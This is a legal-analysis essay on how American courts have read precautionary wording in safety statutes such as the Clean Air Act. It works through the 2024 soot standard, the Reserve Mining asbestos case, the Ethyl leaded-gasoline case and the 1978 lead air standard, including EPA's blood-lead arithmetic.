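# Precautionary wording in safety statutes, how courts have received it, and what it means for an AI law

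## What is a precaution mandate, and what does a court check when an agency acts on one?

A precaution mandate is an instruction in a statute that allows or requires a government agency to act against a harm before anyone has proven it. American safety law contains many of them. Congress usually describes the danger it wants controlled in a sentence or two and leaves an agency to set the legal limit for a pollutant or food additive in a binding rule. A company, state or advocacy group that objects to the rule can ask a federal court to cancel it, and the judges then decide whether the rule fits the wording of the statute.

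Small changes in a mandate's wording can matter a great deal. From 1970 to 1977 the Clean Air Act directed the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list air pollutants with "an adverse effect on public health or welfare". Congress then rewrote the phrase to cover emissions that contribute to pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Both versions appear in the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. The Administrator previously had to judge that a pollutant does harm, but now a reasonable expectation of danger is enough.

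### One rule, from statute to petition

In 2024, EPA lowered its limit on the annual average of fine particles, which newspapers call soot, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter of air. These particles measure about 2.5 micrometers across or less. The rule followed the usual course, with a few exceptions. Senior Judge Douglas Ginsburg recounted its history in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national air rules.

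Under section 108 of the Clean Air Act, *Air quality criteria and control techniques* in the U.S. Code, the EPA Administrator lists pollutants and publishes "criteria" for each one, a survey of the latest science on its effects on people and their surroundings. Section 109 then requires a National Ambient Air Quality Standard (NAAQS), a national limit on the pollutant in outdoor air. Under section 109(b)(1), a primary standard, the kind that protects health, must be one "the attainment and maintenance of which in the judgment of the Administrator ...". EPA may revise a standard in the same manner as it issued it.

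Every five years EPA must complete a "thorough review" of the science and the standards. A committee of seven outside advisers, including at least one physician and one member of the National Academy of Sciences, conducts its own review and makes recommendations.

In 2020 those advisers could not agree about fine particles, and the then Administrator kept the limit at 12. Seventeen states and New York City challenged the decision in the California Attorney General's *Petition for Review*. Such a petition identifies the challengers, the agency action and the provision that gives the court authority to hear the case, and the arguments follow in briefs. The court never ruled on those arguments, because a new administration took office in January 2021 and EPA asked for time to reconsider the decision.

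EPA updated its science survey in May 2022. The advisory committee, by then with mostly new members, agreed unanimously that 12 was too high but split on a replacement. A majority recommended something between 8 and 10, and a minority between 10 and 11. EPA published a proposed rule on January 27, 2023, according to its responses to comments (EPA, 2024). Section 307 of the act sets the next steps. EPA must open a public file, the docket, containing the data behind the proposal, and must explain any important departure from its advisers' recommendations. Anyone may send in comments and evidence. EPA must also give people a chance to speak in person, and keep the file open for thirty days afterwards so that they can rebut what they heard. When it issues the final rule, it must answer each significant comment.

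EPA published that final rule in March 2024. Opponents had sixty days to petition for review, and only the D.C. Circuit could hear the case. Industry groups and a coalition of states filed petitions. The court heard argument in December 2024, and a new administration took office a month later. In November 2025, EPA asked the court to vacate, or cancel, its own rule. On June 26, 2026, the court rejected both the challengers' petitions and EPA's request.

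Business organizations and 25 states asked the Supreme Court on August 28 to take the case, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026). No report of a decision on that request had appeared by early October.

### What the judges have before them

The judges work from a written record and hear no witnesses. Section 307 limits that record to the proposal and its supporting data, the public comments and hearing transcripts, other documents of central relevance that EPA added to the docket, and the final rule with its explanation and responses to comments. Drafts that EPA exchanges with the White House budget office also go into the docket, but they are not part of the record for review. When EPA opposed its own rule in 2025, it could offer the judges new legal arguments but no new evidence.

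Challengers may raise in court only objections that someone raised with the agency "with reasonable specificity" during the comment period. If the grounds for an objection arose later, the challenger must first ask EPA to reopen the matter. The industry groups in *Kentucky* had commented that EPA overlooked relevant studies but did not press the point on appeal, so the judges did not have to decide it.

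### What the statute means, what the facts support, what the agency explained

A court reviewing such a rule works through three questions, and it gives the agency a different amount of room on each.

A court decides for itself what the statute means. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies on legal questions, so the D.C. Circuit used its "independent judgment". The main legal dispute was over timing. EPA had revised the limit only four years after the previous decision and conceded that it had not first done a "thorough review". The judges noted that "thorough" appears in the statute's sentence about five-year reviews but not in the next sentence, which allows earlier revisions. They also thought the challengers' reading was impractical, because EPA would have to re-examine studies that had no bearing on the result before it could respond to new ones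 that did. The court rejected the industry's argument even though EPA itself had by then taken the industry's side. The same issue is now before the Supreme Court. *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that the petitioners fault EPA for not doing a "thorough" scientific review.

Judges are far more reluctant to second-guess an agency on whether the facts support its decision. The Administrator had picked 9 because he wanted the limit to be somewhat below 9.3, the lowest long-term average concentration in the key American health studies. The industry groups replied that EPA's own reasoning supported 10. This was a decent argument, because EPA had written that a limit 15 to 18 percent above the study averages, roughly 10.7 to 11, would generally keep people's exposure below the levels where evidence of harm is strongest. EPA answered that "generally"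 leaves out the people who live where the air is dirtiest, and that a limit below the lowest study average would protect them as well. The court accepted this and added that the record could also have supported numbers other than 9.

The agency must also explain its choice, and a court can reject a poorly explained rule even if the law and the science favor it. EPA had reversed itself within four years, so it had to explain why. It cited new studies, its advisers' unanimous view that 12 was inadequate, and a different weighing of the older evidence. The same court had been less satisfied with EPA's explanation in 1999. According to EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024), the judges upheld the decision to regulate coarse particles but vacated the standards themselves, because EPA had not reasonably explained why it measured coarse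 particles with PM10, which also counts fine ones.

The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on agency conduct, contains the two standards that govern this part of a court's review.

Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors and rationally explained its choice. Under the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision, they set a rule aside if the agency relied on a factor Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or made a decision too implausible to be attributed to its expertise.

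Under substantial-evidence review, judges ask whether the record contains enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the agency's finding. The Administrative Procedure Act applies this test to decisions that follow a formal hearing, and Congress has also written it into some safety statutes for rules made without one.

The Clean Air Act's list of grounds for reversing an air quality standard does not include a lack of substantial evidence, so the court in *Kentucky* reviewed both the factual support and the explanation under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. The states invoked that test's first ground, reliance on a forbidden consideration, and argued that EPA had really been pursuing climate policy and environmental justice. The judges looked for evidence of this in the record and concluded that the claim was conjecture.

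### Five jobs that precautionary words do

Phrases like "adequate margin of safety" serve different purposes, though people often discuss them as if they all meant roughly "be careful". A statute can be cautious in one respect and demanding in another.

Some words in a statute set the trigger, the finding an agency must make before it may regulate. In section 108 the trigger is "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger". The Superfund law on contaminated sites has a different trigger. It covers substances that "may present substantial danger", and in 2026 a D.C. Circuit panel upheld EPA's use of that phrase to cover two long-lasting industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS. The National Law Review's *EPA’s PFAS Superfund Rule Is Here to Stay* summarizes the court's reading as a scientifically possible, substantial risk of harm upon release. A possible risk is a low bar, in large part because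 of the word "may".

Once the trigger is met, the agency must decide how much protection to provide. Section 109 requires "an adequate margin of safety," which means protection beyond the level at which harm has been shown. EPA, following the 1980 *Lead Industries* decision, says the margin is meant to cover inconclusive science and to guard against hazards that research has not yet identified. It does not require zero risk. Section 109 also limits protection to what is "requisite," which EPA reads to mean neither more nor less stringent than necessary.

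A court also checks whether the agency weighed only the factors the statute allows, and most of the litigation is over cost. In section 109(b)(1), the words "based on such criteria" direct the Administrator to the science on a pollutant's effects, and the provision does not mention cost. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Supreme Court held that it bars any consideration of cost. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Court read the phrase "appropriate and necessary", in another part of the same act, to require attention to cost. The challengers in *Kentucky* relied on *Michigan* to argue that, because section 109 calls for revisions "as may be appropriate", EPA must consider cost when deciding whether to revise a standard, even if it cannot do so when choosing the number. The D.C. Circuit answered that Congress had tied "appropriate" to the health provision in the same sentence, and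 that considering cost at the earlier step would have the same forbidden effect. EPA does calculate the costs and benefits of each new standard, but it publishes them for information only.

With the phrase "in the judgment of the Administrator," Congress explicitly gave the decision to the agency. Lawyers call this an express delegation. It matters more now that courts interpret statutes for themselves. Without it, a challenger could argue that "requisite to protect the public health" has one best meaning and that judges should find it. Because Congress included the phrase, judges who interpret the statute for themselves must still respect the Administrator's choice within the limits Congress set. The *Kentucky* panel relied on this delegation when it declined to second-guess the number 9.

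Drafters use the remaining device, the burden of proof, less often. Section 109(c), added in 1977, ordered EPA to set a short-term standard for nitrogen dioxide within a year unless the Administrator found "no significant evidence" that public health required one. Ordinarily, under section 108, the Administrator has to find a danger before listing a pollutant. An undecided Administrator therefore has to set a standard under section 109(c) but cannot list a pollutant under section 108.

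### Why uncertainty makes the wording decisive

Most of these phrases would lead to about the same limit if scientists knew of a concentration below which fine particles hurt nobody. But fine particles are a non-threshold pollutant, meaning that no exposure above zero is known to be harmless, and the studies get harder to interpret as the air gets cleaner.

Two Administrators faced this problem, one in 2020 and the other four years later. The first averaged the typical concentrations reported across the main American studies, got 13.5, which was above the existing limit of 12, and kept the limit. His successor set the limit below the lowest reported concentration, 9.3. He had newer and in some respects better studies, so the two decisions are not perfectly comparable. But much of the difference between them came from how much doubt each man was willing to act on, which no further study could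 have settled. The remaining questions are how much doubt the statute tolerates and whose judgment counts.

This makes review difficult, because a court can demand too much proof or too little. If the D.C. Circuit had required proof that air between 9 and 12 micrograms makes people ill, it would probably have struck down the rule, because EPA had openly acknowledged "uncertainties and limitations" in the population studies it relied on. The margin of safety, which exists to cover what nobody has yet proven, would then have had no effect. If the court had required only the Administrator's word that this was his judgment, he could have chosen 2 or 30, and the conditions Congress attached to his judgment would not have constrained him.

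The judges took a middle course and checked the reasoning instead of the conclusion. This was fairly easy because they could compare the explanation with a specific figure, 9.3, and with the range of 8 to 11 in which every adviser had placed the answer. It is hard to tell from *Kentucky* how firm the check would have been without that figure and range. The case also did not test how far the same wording protects an Administrator who prefers to do less. The court did not say whether a limit of 12 would also have been upheld, and the states' challenge to the 2020 decision had by then been undecided for more than five years.

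## How much proof of harm does the word "endanger" require?

The judges in *Kentucky* could compare EPA's number with published ones. Two federal appeals courts could make no such comparison in the mid-1970s, when they had to decide what "endanger" means in a pollution statute. The experts before them could name the disease they feared but not how likely it was.

### A plant on Lake Superior

In 1955 the Reserve Mining Company began crushing taconite, a low-grade iron ore, at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushing the waste, about 67,000 tons a day, into Lake Superior. The federal government sued in 1972, and Minnesota, Wisconsin, Michigan and several environmental groups joined it. The suit was an ordinary water pollution case until June 1973, when the plaintiffs argued that the waste contained fibers practically identical to amosite, a form of asbestos, and that these were reaching the air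 of Silver Bay and the drinking water of Duluth.

No agency had issued a rule on asbestos in the lake for a court to review. A federal trial judge heard more than 100 witnesses over 139 days and found that the discharges into both air and water "substantially" endangered people's health. In April 1974 he ordered them to stop immediately, which meant closing the plant. The appeals court suspended his order two days later.

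In *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), Judge Bright, writing for a unanimous full court of the Eighth Circuit, reviewed the medical evidence at length, and much of it was inconclusive. Asbestos workers died of cancer at three to four times the expected rate, but they had breathed far more dust than anyone in Silver Bay. Fiber counts indicated that the town's air held more fibers than St. Paul's, though nobody could say how many.

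The evidence on water was even weaker, since nobody knew whether swallowed fibers were harmful. Asbestos workers had a modest excess of stomach and bowel cancers, perhaps because they coughed up fibers and swallowed them. One of the plaintiffs' experts calculated that a person drinking Duluth water for 18 years would swallow about two-thirds as many fibers as an asbestos worker did in four years, but he assumed twice the concentration that the trial judge found. A company expert, using other assumptions, thought it would take 60 years of drinking much dirtier water to match a worker's exposure. Researchers examined tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years and found virtually no fibers from the plant.

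No one had shown that the plant had made anybody ill, but asbestos cancers take at least 20 years to develop and the plant had been running for about 20, so any harm might not have appeared yet. Arnold Brown, the principal expert appointed by the trial judge, testified that he could not predict any cancers in Silver Bay. But asbestos was a known human carcinogen and nobody knew a safe level, so as a physician he wanted it out of the air and water.

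The judges accepted that they could not say harm was more likely than not, or predict any rise in cancer, but they found a "reasonable medical concern" and held that this was enough. The federal water statute allowed the government to sue over pollution "endangering the health or welfare of persons", and they read "endangering" as a precautionary word that covers potential harm. In 1972 Congress had used a stricter phrase, "imminent and substantial endangerment", which suggested that "endangering" alone required less. The court needed this reading only for the water pollution, where the medical evidence was weaker. The plant was also breaking Minnesota's air pollution rules, so the court could order cleaner air without deciding what "endangering" means.

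Uncertainty about the harm also affected the remedy. The statute let a court issue whatever order "the public interest and the equities of the case" required, and the judges weighed unpredictable health effects against the predictable economic effects of closing the plant. Reserve had 3,367 employees and produced about 12 percent of the nation's iron ore. It had also offered to spend $243 million on moving its waste to land and cleaning its air emissions. The Eighth Circuit held that the trial judge should not have closed the plant immediately. It gave Reserve a reasonable time to move its water discharges to a disposal site on land, or a year to shut down if Reserve and the state could not agree on a site. The evidence was stronger for the air emissions, and Reserve had to start reducing those immediately, until the fiber count was about that of a city like St. Paul. Either side could ask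 for a different timetable if new research justified it.

The "reasonable time" lasted more than two years. In *Reserve Mining Company v. Lord* (1976), the Eighth Circuit removed the trial judge for bias and for disregarding its instructions. In *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976), it upheld a deadline of July 7, 1977, for the discharges into the lake to stop, unless the parties resolved the dispute over the site. It also upheld fines for breach of a state permit that prohibited "material adverse effects" on the water. The trial court had treated a "reasonable medical concern" as equivalent to such an effect. The appeals court did not adopt this reasoning, so a concern that was enough to show "endangering" was not automatically enough to show an adverse effect. It upheld the fines because the waste had discolored the water.

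### The lead rule and its first defeat

Section 211 of the Clean Air Act let EPA control or prohibit a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Congress had lead in mind. Refiners had been adding lead compounds to gasoline since 1923 to stop engines from knocking, and by the 1970s cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in American air. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in high doses. But people also take in lead with their food, and some children eat flakes of old lead paint. Once lead is in the blood, its source makes no difference.

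In 1972 EPA proposed a rule based on the claim that lead in air was dangerous above a particular concentration. It dropped that figure after critics attacked it. EPA based the rule it issued in November 1973 on a looser argument, that many people already had too much lead in their blood, cars were a significant source of it, and gasoline was the easiest source to control. The rule required refiners to reduce the average lead content of gasoline in steps, to 0.5 grams per gallon after five years. EPA interpreted "will endanger" to mean "present a significant risk of harm".

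Lead manufacturers and refiners petitioned for review, and a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit threw the rule out by two votes to one in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). Judge Wilkey wrote the opinion. The full court later reversed the result over his dissent, but his panel opinion is a serious argument for demanding more proof.

Wilkey started with the statute's text. Sections 108 and 202, which cover outdoor air and car exhaust, let the Administrator act on what "in his judgment" was harmful, and section 202 also covered emissions "likely" to contribute to dangerous air. Section 211's health trigger had neither phrase, and the section required the Administrator to consider "all relevant medical and scientific evidence" before acting. Wilkey thought these differences were deliberate. Section 211 let EPA ban a product outright and in effect tell refiners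 how to make fuel, and he expected Congress to want firmer proof before EPA used a greater power.

EPA therefore had to show that car exhaust adds a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount causes a significant health hazard. Wilkey did not ask EPA to ignore the lead people get from food, a reading he called "preposterous". But he denied that potential harm can be separated from actual harm. Because people were already breathing the lead, he argued, the only convincing evidence that it would hurt them in the future was that it had hurt them in the past. He also rejected the idea that assessing a risk differs from finding facts, arguing that good professional gamblers assess risks by sticking to facts.

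Wilkey compared EPA's reasoning to a chain running from the gas tank to the bloodstream, which fails if a single link is missing. He thought several were missing. One of EPA's studies had a single subject. Another, from Japan, reported difficulty connecting lead in the air with lead in the blood. In a third, women living 12 feet from a busy road averaged 23.1 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, compared with 17.4 at 125 feet and 17.6 at 400 feet. All three averages were below EPA's own warning level of 40. The White House science office and the Departments of the Interior, Commerce, and Health, Education, and Welfare had also told EPA that the health case against leaded gasoline was weak.

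### One vote the other way

All nine judges of the D.C. Circuit reheard the case, and in March 1976 they upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had dissented from the panel decision, wrote for the majority. In June the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Wright relied heavily on *Reserve Mining*, which was a little circular, because the Eighth Circuit had quoted his panel dissent when it decided what "endangering" meant, so both leading precedents owe a good deal to his reasoning.

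Wright began with the ordinary meaning of "endanger." A hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so danger is something less than actual harm. A statute that allows regulation when there is danger must therefore allow it before harm occurs.

Wright also compared the neighboring sections, but he reached the opposite conclusion. He read the "adverse effect" that section 108 then required as actual harm, because listing a pollutant there set off national standards and compulsory state plans, and Congress would want firm proof first. Wilkey had also reasoned that drastic powers need firm proof, but he had ranked section 211 as the most drastic power and section 108 as the mildest. Since two able judges used the same reasoning to reach opposite conclusions, it probably does not settle much. Wright argued more persuasively that "likely" in section 202 described the link between a car's emissions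 and the pollution, and that the pollution itself still had to be dangerous.

Ethyl Corporation, the maker of lead additives that gave the case its name, argued that even if the harm need not have happened yet, it should at least be probable. Wright rejected this argument, although he admitted that the dictionary definition supported it. He reasoned that danger depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so EPA may find the public endangered "by a lesser risk of a greater harm" as well as by a greater risk of a lesser one. In *Reserve Mining*, cancer was bad enough to justify acting on slight evidence. Wright did not need to decide how small a risk would be enough for lead, because EPA had found a "significant" one.

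Wright answered the remark about gamblers by saying that somebody has to decide how much risk is too much, and that facts alone cannot decide it. He found support in the bill's history. The House version would have required EPA to base its decision on "specific findings", but the final act dropped that requirement for the health trigger and told the Administrator only to consider the evidence. EPA could therefore draw conclusions from suspected relationships, trends, imperfect data and preliminary results. It could not act on "hunches or wild guesses", and it had to give reasons that a court could follow.

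The majority also let EPA consider the combined effect of lead from different sources. If air contributes 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood and food another 30, the total of 60 is dangerous even though neither amount is dangerous alone. EPA could also combine evidence without any single study proving the case, because several inconclusive studies that support the same conclusion make it more likely.

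EPA's calculation of how much lead people absorb from air illustrates its reasoning. In an older experiment, a volunteer who swallowed 600 micrograms of lead a day absorbed about 60 of them and reached the warning level of 40. People absorb 20 to 30 micrograms a day from an ordinary diet. An adult who breathes 20 cubic meters of air a day, with 5 micrograms of lead per cubic meter, and absorbs 30 percent of that lead gets another 30 micrograms (20 × 5 × 0.30). The total is 50 to 60 micrograms a day, so the air in parts of several large cities could bring an ordinary person to or near the warning level. The result depends on the absorption rate, for which EPA tried values from 17 to 37 percent, but two laboratory experiments on people produced figures close to those predicted.

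The majority seems right about how to read such a record. Several weak studies with different flaws can support a conclusion that none of them would support alone, and Wilkey's chain analogy does not allow for this. Proof of past harm would also have been very hard to get. Exposure at current levels had lasted 15 to 20 years at most, and because everyone breathed leaded air, researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. Nor could they ethically give volunteers harmful doses of lead.

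Wilkey's better point is that if danger is partly a policy judgment and the evidence for it may be merely suggestive, judges can do little to stop an agency that has made up its mind. EPA had kept its goal while changing its rationale. The dissenters also complained that EPA had relied on studies the public had no proper chance to criticize. Wright replied that the significant new material had been open to comment well before the decision, and that an industry group had submitted the Japanese study. But he partly conceded Wilkey's point, writing that on the same record of more than 10,000 pages, the D.C. Circuit "might well have sustained" a decision not to regulate lead on health grounds. The word "endanger" therefore allowed EPA to act but left the decision largely to the Administrator.

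### Equal expected harm, and unknown probability

Wright's idea that danger combines probability and severity is easiest to see with numbers. Take two invented fuel additives. The first has an 80 percent chance of killing 100 people, and the second has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 800,000. The expected number of deaths, probability times severity, is the same for both:

0.8 × 100 = 80

0.0001 × 800,000 = 80

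Ethyl's test would let EPA regulate only the first additive, because only its harm is probable, while Wright's would let EPA treat the second as a danger too. He wrote that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Taken literally, this means the lowest sufficient probability is *k*/*H*, where *H* is the number of deaths and *k* is the expected number of deaths needed to count as a danger. If *k* is 80, a harm of 100 deaths needs a probability of 80 percent, and a harm of 800,000 deaths needs only 1 in 10,000. The court never gave *k* a value and probably did not intend so strict a formula.

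Now suppose that nobody knows how likely the second additive is to kill. One competent scientist thinks the probability is 1 in 100, and another thinks it is 1 in 10 million. The expected deaths are 8,000 on the first estimate and 0.08 on the second, so the estimates fall on either side of the threshold of 80. Averaging them does not help much, because the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary mean of the two probabilities is about 1 in 200, which gives 4,000 expected deaths. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 32,000, which gives 25. EPA could regulate on the first average but not on the second, and the word "endanger" does not indicate which average to use.

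The judges in *Reserve Mining* were in roughly this position, since they had no probability of harm to multiply by its severity. They relied on the fact that asbestos kills people at high doses, on a plausible theory that lower doses might do so by another route, and on a physician's unwillingness to wait, but they gave the company time to comply. Similarly, in the lead case, nobody disputed the poisoning at 80 micrograms, and the argument was about 40. Neither court faced a hazard that had never hurt anyone at any dose, and it is not obvious that a "reasonable medical concern" covers such a hazard.

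### What Congress changed in 1977

*Ethyl* was a fragile basis for interpreting the whole act, because it was decided by one vote and covered only one of the act's triggers for regulation. Wright himself read section 108 as still requiring actual harm. Congress had begun revising the act in 1975 for other reasons, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977), and the need became clearer as the cleanup deadlines set in 1970 proved unrealistic. President Carter signed the *Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* on August 7.

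After the amendments, the main health triggers shared the phrase "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger," which Congress put into section 108 and the provisions on factories, cars, aircraft and fuel. In section 211, the new wording also removed most of what Wilkey had relied on. It dropped the word "will" and referred to the Administrator's judgment, which the old health trigger had not. It also covered emissions that contribute to dangerous pollution, so a manufacturer could no longer insist that EPA consider its product in isolation.

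The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce explained the change in its 1977 report on the bill. The committee endorsed the *Ethyl* majority's approach and wanted it applied across the act's health provisions. The Administrator was to weigh risks and project trends without waiting for proof of actual harm, take account of exposure from all sources, and protect people who are unusually sensitive to pollution. The committee recognized that he would often work with limited data at the edge of medical knowledge. Under *Ethyl*, judges were to check that his reasoning was rational and leave the weighing of risks to him.

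Under the new phrase, a court can still check whether the Administrator's anticipation of harm is reasonable. The phrase does not set how unlikely a harm can be before anticipating it becomes unreasonable, so *k* is as unsettled as it was in 1976. The rewrite also changed only the Clean Air Act. Workplace safety law kept its own wording, which the Supreme Court read as more demanding in the 1980 benzene case. The Court did not consider whether EPA may decline to make a finding at all until *Massachusetts v. EPA* in 2007.

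In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit gave "great deference" to EPA's interpretation of "will endanger", which courts can no longer do after *Loper Bright*. But Judge Wright also said he thought the interpretation was correct, and since 1977 an agency defending precaution under the Clean Air Act has been able to point to the statute's text.

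## How did "adequate margin of safety" carry the 1978 lead standard through court?

In *Ethyl*, EPA only had to show that lead in gasoline endangers people. In 1976, environmental groups won a court order making EPA list lead as an outdoor air pollutant. Section 109 then required EPA to say how much lead the air may contain, which was a harder question. EPA's *National Primary and Secondary Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (1978) set the limit at 1.5 micrograms per cubic meter, averaged over a calendar quarter. Of the 29 companies and industry groups that commented, 20 wanted a limit of 5 instead.

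Writing for the D.C. Circuit, Judge Wright upheld the limit in *Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA* on June 27, 1980. Some of his answers to the industry rest on the phrase "adequate margin of safety" and others on EPA's evidence. The difference matters because a later agency can rely on the same wording but needs its own evidence.

### From a child's blood to a limit on air

EPA set the air standard by working backwards from the level of lead in young children's blood. It chose children aged 1 to 5 as the group to protect because lead affects them at lower doses than adults and they put dusty hands and objects in their mouths, and nobody seriously disputed that choice.

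The EPA then had to decide how much lead a child's blood can safely hold. The scientific review that section 108 requires listed lead's effects by blood level, in micrograms per deciliter (a tenth of a liter). At 10, lead starts to inhibit an enzyme. At 15 to 20, protoporphyrin begins to build up in red blood cells, which means lead is interfering with the production of heme, the part of hemoglobin that binds oxygen. Anemia appears at about 40, deficits in thinking and behavior at 50 to 60, and severe brain damage at 80 to 100.

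EPA settled on 30 micrograms per deciliter of blood as the most lead any child should have. It judged that lead at that level disturbed heme production enough to count as harm, and it wanted the limit to be somewhat below the level that causes anemia and further below the level that damages the nervous system. The federal Center for Disease Control also used 30 when it screened children for lead poisoning. EPA's December 1977 proposal had been more cautious, treating the first rise in protoporphyrin as harmful, but EPA gave that up after critics questioned whether so slight a change matters.

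Children who breathe the same air end up with different amounts of lead in their blood, so a limit that keeps the typical child at 30 would leave half of them above it. Blood lead follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the individual levels form a bell curve. EPA assumed a geometric standard deviation, the measure of spread for such a curve, of 1.3. If the geometric mean (here also the level of the middle child) is 15, then a level of 30 lies

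ln(30 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(1.3) ≈ 2.64

standard deviations above it, and a little over 99.5 percent of children fall below 30. EPA therefore made 15 its target for the population. It wanted such a high percentage because the country had about 20 million children under 5, and some of them were unusually vulnerable because of their genes, their diet or where they lived. Even so, it estimated that about 20,600 children in central cities would exceed 30 if the air there just met the limit.

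An air standard does not control the lead that children get from food, paint and other sources. EPA assigned 12 of the 15 micrograms to those sources. Studies that traced lead by its isotopes pointed to about 10, and children living where the air held little lead averaged 12.7. That left 3 micrograms for air. The last step was to convert blood lead into air lead. EPA calculated from three main studies that each extra microgram per cubic meter of air adds between 1.7 and 1.95 micrograms per deciliter to the blood, and it used 2. The limit follows:

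(15 − 12) ÷ 2 = 1.5

Wright sets out the same figures in his opinion. The formula is sensitive to small changes because it subtracts 12 from a number that is only slightly larger. In the last column below, one figure changes at a time while the others stay the same.

| EPA's choice | Another figure in the record | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe level for a child: 30 | 40, favored by industry | 4.0 |
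| Children below that level: 99.5% | 98.7% | about 2.4 |
| Spread of blood levels: 1.3 | 1.5 | no lead in air at all |
| Lead from other sources: 12 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Lead from other sources: 12 | 13.5, used by California | 0.75 |
| Blood lead per unit of air lead: 2 | 1.3, favored by industry | 2.3 |

EPA considered raising its target from 15 to 16.7, which would have raised the limit by more than half. It refused because the higher target would have protected a smaller share of children, though the difference was less than one percentage point.

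EPA said it had put the margin of safety mainly into two of these choices, the 30 and the 99.5 percent. Elsewhere it claimed to have made careful estimates that stopped short of the "precautionary extreme", and its figure for spread supports that claim. Studies had found values from 1.3 to 1.5, and recent data from New York City suggested 1.4 or 1.5. At 1.5, the target would have to drop to about 10.6, less than the 12 EPA had already assigned to other sources. EPA kept 1.3, reasoning that some of the observed spread came from measurement error.

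EPA made a similar choice about the 12. It conceded that children often got more lead than this from other sources, but wrote that a higher figure would make the standard "exceptionally stringent" without addressing the main source of exposure. EPA seems to have based this choice more on the standard that would result than on evidence about lead in children's blood.

### Cost, and effects that are not "clearly harmful"

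St. Joe Minerals, a lead producer, argued that nobody can decide whether a margin is "adequate" without considering its cost and whether factories can achieve it. Wright called this "totally without merit". When Congress wanted EPA to weigh cost, it wrote that into the statute, as in section 111 on new factories. The Senate committee that drafted the 1970 act had expected some plants to close. It explained the margin of safety as protection against "hazards which research has not yet identified", and the cost of compliance has no bearing on those hazards. In 1977, Dow Chemical had asked Congress to add social and economic factors to section 109, which suggests that the section did not already include them. The Supreme Court later took the same view in *Whitman*.

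The Lead Industries Association, the trade body that gave the case its name, argued that Congress had worried about costs and had therefore allowed EPA to protect people only against effects that are "clearly harmful". This was subtler than claiming that EPA itself had to weigh costs, and it had some decent support. Senator Edmund Muskie, one of the act's main architects, had described the national standards as minimal, and Wright himself had written in a footnote to *Ethyl* that "adverse effect" means actual harm.

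Wright replied that the footnote concerned the decision to list a pollutant, and that Congress had since rewritten the criterion for listing. The Senate report called for "an absence of adverse effects", and he could not find where the association had got the word "clearly". If "clearly" meant that doctors must agree before EPA acts, he reasoned, the margin of safety requirement ruled that out, because Congress had told EPA to allow for effects that research has not yet uncovered and for effects whose medical significance is in dispute. He also quoted an earlier D.C. Circuit decision that called the duty to guard against unknown dangers a "veritable paradox" that the margin of safety exists to reconcile.

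This was the wording's most important effect in the case. Wright's answer is convincing for harms nobody has discovered, but more of a stretch for disputed ones. Scientists had already identified the rise in protoporphyrin but disagreed about whether it is bad for a child. The Senate's remark about hazards not yet identified does not obviously cover that disagreement. The phrase "in the judgment of the Administrator", on which Wright also relied, seems a better basis for it. Wright also did not let EPA treat every bodily change as harm. EPA accepted that it could act only against adverse effects, and it had decided that the changes at 15 to 20 were not yet adverse.

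### One margin or several

The statute requires "an adequate margin of safety", in the singular, but St. Joe and the association both said that EPA had added at least four, in the safe level of 30, the 99.5 percent, the lead assigned to other sources and the air-to-blood ratio. St. Joe proposed a method with only one, in which EPA would find the highest concentration in air that does no harm and then subtract a margin from it.

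EPA answered that it had allowed for a margin only twice and that its other figures were best estimates from conflicting studies. It had considered subtracting a margin at the end but thought this impractical because lead reaches children by so many routes.

Wright held that the statute does not prescribe a method for providing a margin of safety. The Administrator can subtract a margin at the end or build it into earlier steps. Congress left that policy choice to the Administrator, who must explain it. Wright agreed that an estimate differs from a margin but admitted that no "bright line" separates them. He thought the label mattered little because either kind of choice must be reasonable in light of the evidence.

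The industry was right that several cautious choices in a row can produce a limit much stricter than any one of them suggests, and a court that checks each choice separately may miss this. The objection is much weaker here because EPA had also made choices that loosened the limit. St. Joe's alternative would have been hard to carry out too. It required a known harmless concentration as a starting point, and a House committee had concluded in 1977 that such thresholds are largely an illusion for air pollutants.

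### What the evidence had to show

Precautionary wording could not by itself establish the number 30. The association contended that a rise in protoporphyrin is "subclinical", meaning detectable in a laboratory but harmless to a child. Wright answered that "subclinical" describes only how doctors detect an effect, not whether it matters. The scientific survey gave reasons to think the rise does matter. It signals trouble in the parts of the cell that produce energy, may use up the body's reserve capacity to make heme, and suggests that lead could be disrupting the same process in other organs. Several of the association's own experts agreed that screening children at 30 is sound preventive practice.

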